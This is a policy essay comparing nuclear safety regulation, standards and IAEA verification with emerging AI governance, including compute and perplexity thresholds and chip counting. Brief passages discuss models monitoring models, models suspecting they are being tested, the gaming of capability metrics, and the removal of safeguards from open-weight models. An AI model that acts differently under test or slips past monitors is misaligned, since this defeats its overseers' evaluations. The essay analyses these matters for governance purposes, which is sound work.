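Formal European standards are taking longer than the Code. In 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, mainly for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. Their members are national standards bodies, and industry experts do much of the drafting. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing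 the duties for high-risk uses, partly because the standards were not ready. The duties for general-purpose AI could go ahead because a smaller group had already written the Code.

### California and other states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

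The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which partly fills the gap in the EU's law. The law protects employees who report such dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

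California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework, but the developer still writes the framework and chooses which of its documents is the legally binding one. Anthropic notes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. California may therefore be unable to enforce Anthropic's best-known safety promises.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws could be short-lived, because the Trump administration has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework was still a proposal as of July 2026. If Congress adopted it without replacing the state laws' duties with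 federal ones, developers would have fewer binding rules in the US than they have now.

### China

China's main rules for developers are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the authorities before launch. Officials can test the model and ask for changes, and hundreds of services have passed this review. If a company breaks the rules, the authorities can warn it, order it to correct the problem or suspend the service.

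A national standard prepared by a committee of officials, researchers and companies has been in force since 1 November 2025. It sets numerical thresholds, which most frontier AI rules lack. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer.

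China's approval system is the nearest thing to a nuclear licence for AI in any major country, but it has a different purpose. The tests cover discrimination, privacy, commercial wrongdoing and, above all, political content, since the rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". They do little to establish whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The rules also do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in mainland China. China has shown that a government can require approval before launch and still have a thriving AI industry, but not yet that such a system can control the most serious dangers.

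### Technical bodies

Several organisations write AI standards or test models but have no power over developers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations. Experts from companies do much of the drafting. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how managers review them.

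A company can pay an accredited firm to audit it against this standard and issue a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. A company that later fails an audit can lose its certificate but not its right to sell AI. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but a well-managed company could still release a dangerous model. A standard-setting body for AI would therefore need standards for the models as well as for the people in charge of them.

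In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and organisations can use it to plan how they will identify, measure and reduce risks. NIST also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. AI News (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI assess their models before release.

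Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and studies how well safeguards work. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and staffed it partly with researchers from leading AI companies. The institute is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand access, so developers decide what it can see and when. They can also release a model against its advice.

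Like the IAEA's review missions, these institutes depend on an invitation. But they have current technical knowledge, which nuclear regulators in the 1950s had to build up while already licensing reactors. If a government later gave a regulator power over AI releases, the institute could supply many of the regulator's first inspectors. The risk is that developers may share less with testers who could one day block their releases.

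### Money and staff

The companies are far richer than any of the bodies that check them. In its securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. It takes in the IAEA's regular annual budget of more than €400 million in about three days. Only about a tenth of that budget goes to nuclear safety and security. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

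Revenue overstates how much money a company has to spare. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, roughly as much as the IAEA's yearly budget. Nuclear operators can also be much larger than the agency. EDF's sales were nearly €119 billion in 2024, well above Anthropic's current annualized revenue, and few people would blame the IAEA's weaknesses on EDF's size.

The IAEA can manage with a small budget because national regulators do most of the supervision of plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission alone has recently spent close to $1 billion a year, most of it from fees it charges the industry. AI regulators are much smaller. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025 to handle the whole AI Act and support European AI companies.

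Fees could solve much of the funding problem for an AI regulator too. Staff and compute would be harder to get, because developers pay very high salaries and own or rent most of the hardware that testers need. The size of penalties also matters. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be a stronger deterrent, at about $2 billion based on the company's third-quarter pace.

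### The nuclear and AI layers side by side

AI has rough counterparts to several nuclear institutions, but most of them cannot inspect a developer without its consent or stop a release. "Missing" in the table marks a nuclear layer, or an important part of one, that frontier AI lacks.

| Nuclear layer | Nearest AI counterpart | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' own safety rules | Company safety frameworks | Mainly the company itself | Internal action; a possible fine in California |
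| Peer review by INPO and WANO | Frontier Model Forum; White House Accord. Missing: inspections and grades by peers | Under the accord, an auditor that each company hires | No formal penalty |
| Mutual insurance through NEIL | Missing | Nobody | Nothing |
| National regulator with licensing power | China's registration system, mainly for content; the EU's AI Office, which cannot license. Missing: a US federal regulator | Chinese officials; the AI Office | Suspension in China; fines or withdrawal from the market in the EU |
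| IAEA safety standards | ISO/IEC 42001; NIST's framework; the EU Code of Practice. Missing: a worldwide standard for frontier models that governments have agreed | Private certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001; nobody for NIST's framework; the AI Office for the Code | Loss of a certificate; EU penalties if the developer has also broken the AI Act |
| IAEA review missions | Tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | The institutes, if the developer agrees | Advice only |
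| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Missing | Nobody | Nothing |
| IAEA safeguards inspections | Missing | Nobody | Nothing |

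## What could an AI safety standard measure?

A worldwide standard for frontier AI would have to define "safe enough" in a way that outsiders could check. Nuclear standards can do this partly because radiation is easy to measure. Workers in a nuclear plant wear a small meter that records their radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv). Most countries limit a worker's dose to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. The usual limit for the public is 1 mSv a year from nuclear plants and similar sources. The average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources.

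Radiation dose is a good quantity to limit because it is closely related to harm. Researchers have followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades, so they know roughly how the risk of cancer rises with dose, although they still argue about very small doses. The same limits can also apply to any kind of reactor. An AI model might help someone make a weapon, break into a computer network or give bad medical advice to a million people, and there is no common unit for adding these harms together.

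### Calculating the risk of an accident

Dose limits are most useful while a plant is running normally. Engineers guard against accidents with defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that a single failure does not hurt anyone. The IAEA describes five levels: sound design, controls that catch faults early, safety systems for the accidents designers expect, measures to contain worse ones, and emergency plans for the people nearby. The principle is mostly qualitative and does not specify how reliable each layer must be.

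Probabilistic risk assessment gives numerical estimates of risk. Analysts list the faults that could start an accident and use a diagram called an event tree to follow each one through the plant's safety systems. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Its emergency generators fail to start one time in 100. If they fail, a pump that runs on the reactor's steam can cool the core until power returns, but it fails one time in 20.

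| What happens after the power loss | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| The generators fail, but the pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.000475 |
| Both fail, and the core is damaged | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.000025 |

The last figure is the core damage frequency from this fault, once in 40,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That is well below the US benchmark of once in 10,000, but the benchmark applies to the total from all faults, so a real assessment would repeat the calculation for fires, broken pipes and many other faults besides the one in this imaginary plant. The NRC uses the benchmark to help decide which problems and proposed changes matter most, and it is not a legal limit.

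Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose one power loss in 200 comes from an event that also disables both the generators and the pump. These events alone would damage the core 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 times a year. Adding the earlier figure gives about 0.000275, or once in 3,600 reactor-years, and the plant misses the benchmark by a wide margin. Both systems are as reliable as before in an ordinary power loss, but nearly all the risk comes from a cause that was missing from the first calculation.

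Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency generators, and the tsunami left only one of them working. Two others stayed dry, but the water ruined the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. Having many generators helped little because one wave could reach so much of the system. Modern assessments include shared causes of failure, but only the ones analysts have thought of.

The world's nuclear power plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 if the three reactors at Fukushima count as a single accident. Both rates are higher than the American benchmark, although many of the reactors were old or outside the United States. Risk assessment is more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for forecasting how often reactors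 will melt down.

The warning about shared causes also applies to AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another for harmful actions, alongside ordinary computer security. If both models come from the same developer, a flaw in their training could affect both, and multiplying their separate failure rates would make the pair look much safer than it is. A standard could require developers to show that their layers of protection would fail for different reasons. Developers could do much of this without knowing exact probabilities.

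### Training compute

AI laws most often use training compute as their threshold, set at 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Belfield (2024) explains this choice in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but developers often learn this only after training a model, or even after releasing it, whereas they can estimate compute before training. A high threshold also spares small companies, since very few of them can afford such large training runs.

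Nuclear regulators once had a similar shortcut. In 1950 advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a formula for how far people should live from a reactor: the distance in miles was 0.01 times the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor, producing about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17 miles of empty land in every direction. Power companies wanted to build closer to their customers, so regulators began to accept strong containment buildings in place of distance. The required distance then depended on the reactor's containment as well as its size.

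Compute may be going the same way. Belfield assumed that progress would continue to depend mainly on compute and warned that the case for such rules would weaken if algorithms improved significantly, as they since have. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. This doesn't show that Anthropic falls outside California's law, which also counts the compute used to refine a model later and can cover a company because of a single larger model. But it does suggest that some of the world's most capable models could fall below California's threshold.

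A threshold for training also doesn't account for what happens afterwards. Many models now "reason" before they answer, and giving a model more time to do this can make it more capable without more training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described this as a challenge to laws that rely on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. The rapid gains of 2026 make that look wrong, but longer reasoning is still a problem for these laws.

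Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but they would have to keep doing so as training becomes more efficient, and each lower threshold would cover more harmless models. Compute is still useful for deciding which developers a regulator should look at first, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular model is safe.

### OpenAI's proposal: perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and testers record the probability it gave to the token that came next. If this is typically one in four, the perplexity is 4, and the model's uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely answers. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the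 logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use log-perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but didn't know what they would be.

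OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wrote that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI had proposed a unit of measurement but not yet a standard. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

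Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it also reflects improvements in efficiency. If a developer trains an equally strong model with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity will still show its strength. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

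Comparing models from different companies is harder because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their average losses per token are then 0.92 and 0.67, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's mathematics model. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put its models misleadingly close to any limit. Testers can easily correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of words instead of the number of tokens. They would also need to agree on the text and keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

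Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

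Kaplan also thought companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

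*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. It compares downloadable models that have the same perplexity but different release dates. Their ability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would move staff and money to the other stages of training.

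Kaplan's case against relying on perplexity alone is convincing, and Pachocki did write of "other measurements". The more basic problem with perplexity as a safety standard is that even OpenAI cannot say what a model scoring 0.69 will be able to do, whereas a radiation dose has a known relation to cancer. Perplexity would work better as an alarm, prompting a regulator to test a developer's new model more closely when it scores far below the last one.

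### Tests for dangerous abilities

Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. For overall ability, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, offers a statistical method that puts the results of many tests on one scale, so people can compare models that were never given the same test. But a high score could come from skill at chess problems or at hacking, which have very different implications for safety.

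Developers therefore also test for particular dangers. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum describes such a test for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. That difference is much closer to a measurement of danger than compute or perplexity is, and a standard could set a maximum for it.

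The result corresponds to only one number in an event tree. To calculate the risk of an attack, an analyst would also need to know how many people will try, how often the developer's safeguards will fail and whether the attackers can get the materials. The first depends on human intentions, and nobody has good data on it.

Tests also have statistical limits. If a model resists 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. The attempts must also resemble those of real attackers, who will look for whatever the testers left out.

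A developer can argue that a model is safe because it failed at simpler versions of a dangerous task, but this argument no longer works once the model succeeds at them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that models are beginning to pass the tests that developers cite when they decide to release them. It suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet. These would show how capable a model is, but success at an open problem in mathematics is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon.

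Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one alignment evaluation in AISI's December 2026 report, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it can combine several kinds of evidence. Britain requires the operator of a nuclear site to write one, and the regulator checks it for weaknesses. Belfield suggests that AI developers could submit a similar case before they train a frontier model. Regulators might eventually refuse permission if the case didn't convince them.

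An AI safety case might argue that a model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon. If the model can, the developer would have to show that safeguards stop almost all such requests and that staff would notice the rest in time. A reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately. Safety cases also suit a technology that changes quickly, because developers can replace an outdated test without waiting for the standard to change.

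A safety case can be biased because the person writing it already wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the fire hazard, largely because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe given its long record. A standard for AI safety cases would need to specify who reviews them and what evidence is too weak to count. The reviewers would need enough expertise to challenge the developer and no financial incentive to approve its case.

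### Process standards

A company's working practices are easier to measure than what its model might do. Since 1970, American nuclear plants have had to follow 18 quality assurance criteria, which cover tasks such as controlling drawings, checking purchased parts and keeping test records. An inspector can see whether a record exists and whether someone signed it before the plant started up.

Similar rules for AI could cover who approves a release, how staff report problems and how long a company keeps its records. Protection against model theft is partly measurable too. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. A regulator could require one of these levels and test compliance by hiring experts to try to break in.

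Process standards help least when nobody knows the right process. Engineers knew how to make a sound weld before regulators required them to keep records of it. AI developers still have no reliable way to give a model the goals they intend. Good records won't provide one, but they would make it easier to find out what went wrong.

### How nuclear rules became numerical

AI lacks the measurements on which nuclear standards depend. People who favour a standard-setting body for AI can argue that this doesn't make AI unready for one, because nuclear regulators didn't begin with those measurements either.

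Nuclear regulators licensed dozens of reactors without knowing precisely how likely a major accident was. In a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, experts' guesses ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor each year, and according to the study, the exact figure would probably never be known. Regulators told designers to prepare for the "maximum credible accident" and used their own judgment about what was credible.

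The first full risk assessment came out in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers later found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, when operators mishandled a small leak. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks as a greater danger than the huge pipe breaks that worried most regulators. The NRC began to take the method more seriously, and in 1986 it adopted numerical safety goals.

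Nuclear regulators could measure harm from the beginning. In 1934, eight years before the first reactor ran, American experts recommended a daily dose limit for people who worked with X-rays and radium. Regulators still had to learn how likely accidents were. An AI body would have to do that and also decide what to count as harm.

Nuclear analysts also had time to collect data. Hundreds of reactors use similar pumps and valves for decades, so analysts can count how often these parts fail. Developers replace frontier models within months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one didn't. But hundreds of millions of people use the leading models, so a common fault will show up within days. The risk of rare disasters is harder to measure, as it was for reactors.

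More experience may not be enough to learn how to measure AI safety. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight depends on people being able to evaluate a system independently, and that this becomes harder as the system's abilities overtake theirs. Nuclear engineers never faced this difficulty, because the reactors they were learning to measure were not becoming more intelligent. Rost bases the argument on one person's ratings of six cases and presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

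For deliberate attacks, though, the NRC still bases its rules on a description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and skills, rather than on an estimate of how often terrorists will attack. It also sends a team to stage a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years. An AI body could set a similar standard for deliberate misuse. For example, it could specify a team of three biology graduates with six months and $100,000, and require developers to show that such a team could not get dangerous help from a model.

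Accident figures would take longer to produce, and they would depend on good records of failures and near misses. The American nuclear industry began sharing such records properly only after the Three Mile Island accident, more than 20 years after its first power plants opened. An AI body could require developers to report failures and near misses in a common format from its first year.

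## Could inspectors check AI as they check nuclear material?

Developers' reports are much more useful if outsiders can check them. Since the early 1960s, the IAEA has used its safeguards system to check what governments say about their nuclear material. Inspectors try to establish whether all the uranium and plutonium is where the government says it is, and whether the government has any more that it hasn't reported.

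### From a declaration to the Security Council

Every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement that puts all its nuclear material under safeguards. The government then declares to the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and the type, amount, form (such as powder or gas) and location of the material there. For a new plant, it must send the first design information as soon as it decides to build.

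The plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Staff measure what arrives and leaves, and from time to time they count everything on the site. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. They weigh containers, hold radiation detectors against them and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories.

Inspectors also leave seals and cameras behind. A seal shows at the next visit whether somebody has opened a container, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Cameras record movements in places such as used-fuel ponds. If the seals are intact and the pictures show nothing odd, inspectors don't need to measure everything again.

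How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors can check fresh fuel for an ordinary power station about once a year.

This system was good at checking governments' declarations but poor at finding undeclared activities. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement in force in 144 countries by the end of 2025. It requires a government to report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also lets inspectors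 visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. A few particles may reveal that someone enriched uranium in a room years earlier.

If the evidence does not match the declaration, the IAEA asks the government to explain. The agency's head reports unresolved cases to the Board of Governors, which can find the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency itself can do little more to penalize a country than withdraw help and suspend its membership rights. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

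Those five (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are also the countries the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and it does not require them to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered some civil plants, and the IAEA chooses a few of these to inspect. It has no access to their weapons sites.

That exemption would be a serious problem for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to start with two countries that have never accepted compulsory inspection of all their nuclear material.

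### Eight tonnes of plutonium

Safeguards accounting rests on one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel and handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. It starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, so it should have 600 kg left. Staff count 590 kg, which leaves 10 kg missing on paper.

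The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. If a plant measures 8 tonnes of plutonium with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. If the plant's accounts show a 10 kg gap, probably no plutonium is missing, but the accounts could look the same if someone had stolen enough for several bombs.

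Suppose the 80 kg is a standard deviation, the usual measure of random error. Inspectors who accept false alarms 5% of the time can then catch 95% of thefts only if the amount stolen is at least about 3.3 times that error. That is about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

Counting more often helps, because the plant handles about 670 kg in a month and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month, and a thief could take a little each time.

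Real plants have had gaps of this kind. In 2003 Japan reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai was 206 kg of plutonium short after about 25 years, or 3% of all the plutonium it had separated. Officials later reduced the figure to 59 kg, mainly by correcting their estimates of how much had gone into waste or decayed. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen, but the accounts alone could not rule out theft. The IAEA therefore depends heavily on cameras, seals and on-site inspectors at large plants.

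### Which nuclear tools suit AI?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the IAEA's methods one at a time rather than taking up the general argument about an IAEA for AI. She lists 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and groups them by whether the information comes from the government, the IAEA's own fieldwork, or other sources such as news reports and satellite images.

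For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart in model development and in compute. She then asked how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start. She discusses three of the tools at length.

| IAEA tool | What it does | AI counterpart | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Gathers news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, for analysts to check | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
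| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets governments report more than they must, such as trade in uranium ore | Developers publish incidents, test results and their participation in audits | Medium, because it depends on the companies |
| Physical Inventory Listing | Itemises all the nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs a body with the power to demand it |

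Krawec rates the tools on how easy they would be to introduce, not on how much they would reveal. A public database would rarely expose something a developer had kept secret. Voluntary reports are useful to the IAEA partly because it can compare them with compulsory ones, but for most AI companies there would be much less compulsory reporting to compare them with. The hardware list would be the hardest of the three for a dishonest developer to get around. Listing chips is not technically difficult, but the list scores lowest because there is no authority for it.

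Many of the IAEA's other tools transfer badly to AI because, as Krawec notes, they depend on measuring nuclear material. Wiping surfaces for uranium dust has no obvious AI equivalent, since a model leaves no residue in the building where it was trained. Seals and cameras should transfer better, because inspectors could use them to check that nobody has removed chips from a data centre or rewired them.

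The IAEA's most useful practice to copy may be comparing sources, which Krawec also recommends. A government that lies to the IAEA has to make its declaration agree with trade records, satellite pictures and the inspectors' own samples. Krawec's ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has yet tried most of the AI versions of these checks.

Some checks on AI don't need the inspected country's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that a country can use from outside, such as satellite images, from those that need the other side's consent and those that depend on rules about the chips themselves. An inspectorate could start with the outside methods while governments argued about the rest.

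### Counting chips

Suppose inspectors did have the hardware list, and it showed 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that maximum. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is three times California's threshold for a frontier model, which this data centre would pass after 29 days.

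Inspectors could also check the site's electricity use. A chip of this kind uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 chips would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. The site could not easily hide that from the power company. If it used 210 megawatts, inspectors could ask whether it had another 50,000 chips. They would need to know the model of chip, because newer models do more work for each watt.

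In some ways chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so the count at the end of an accounting period should be exact. Inspectors also don't need to check every chip. If 5% of the chips on the list were missing, checking 60 at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time.

Losing a small share of the chips also matters less than losing a small share of the plutonium. One per cent of the plutonium in the earlier example could make ten bombs, while one per cent of the chips, or 1,000, would take almost 25 years to repeat the 90-day training run.

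The plutonium figure has stayed at 8 kg for decades, while the AI equivalent would keep shrinking. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After a little more than four years, 1,000 chips could do in 90 days what had taken 100,000 chips the same time. Inspectors would then have to check much smaller data centres, which are far more numerous.

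Chip counts and power meters also give only an upper limit on the compute that went into a model. The same 90 days of electricity could have gone into one large training run, a hundred small experiments or millions of customers' questions. The pattern of use can help inspectors tell these apart, since customers ask more questions by day than by night, but an operator could disguise it. Even the total compute is uncertain, because chips can perform roughly twice as many operations a second with less precise numbers.

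Even a correct total would not show what the developer had made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for safety. It suggests that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, but says the science is too undeveloped for that.

The biggest difference from nuclear material is that AI models can be copied. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the plant has 8 kg less, and the accounting equation depends on that. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a trillion of them, at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance.

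Some developers publish their models' weights. Gomes points out that people can then run smaller models on their own computers, where a cloud provider cannot monitor them. Inspectors counting chips would miss the removal of a model's safeguards, which can take only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes, according to a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Gomes cites.

### Intangible software, tangible chips

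Belfield argues that outsiders could monitor the training of an AI model because it needs huge amounts of equipment and energy. He compares a training run to uranium enrichment, since both are slow, expensive and visible. Critics of an IAEA for AI often say that it could not work because software is intangible, but Belfield accepts this only for the finished model.

Belfield adds that the supply of chips is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls many kinds of equipment that have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Each kind has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. In his view, a worldwide register of these chips could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

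Those figures date from September 2024. They are good evidence that AI has a physical bottleneck, but the concentration of suppliers makes monitoring easier only as long as it lasts and the companies cooperate. The main suppliers Belfield identifies are in the United States and allied countries, and China has strong reasons to develop its own. He thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years or even decades away.

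Smuggling also happens, though on a modest scale so far. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The training run in the example would take almost five years on that many chips, but they could run a copied model immediately.

Belfield suggests that inspectors could time chips' replies to help verify where the chips are. An inspector's computer sends a chip a mathematical problem that only that chip can solve, and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 500 km away. The method would work best on chips designed for it, and those already in use would need another kind of check.

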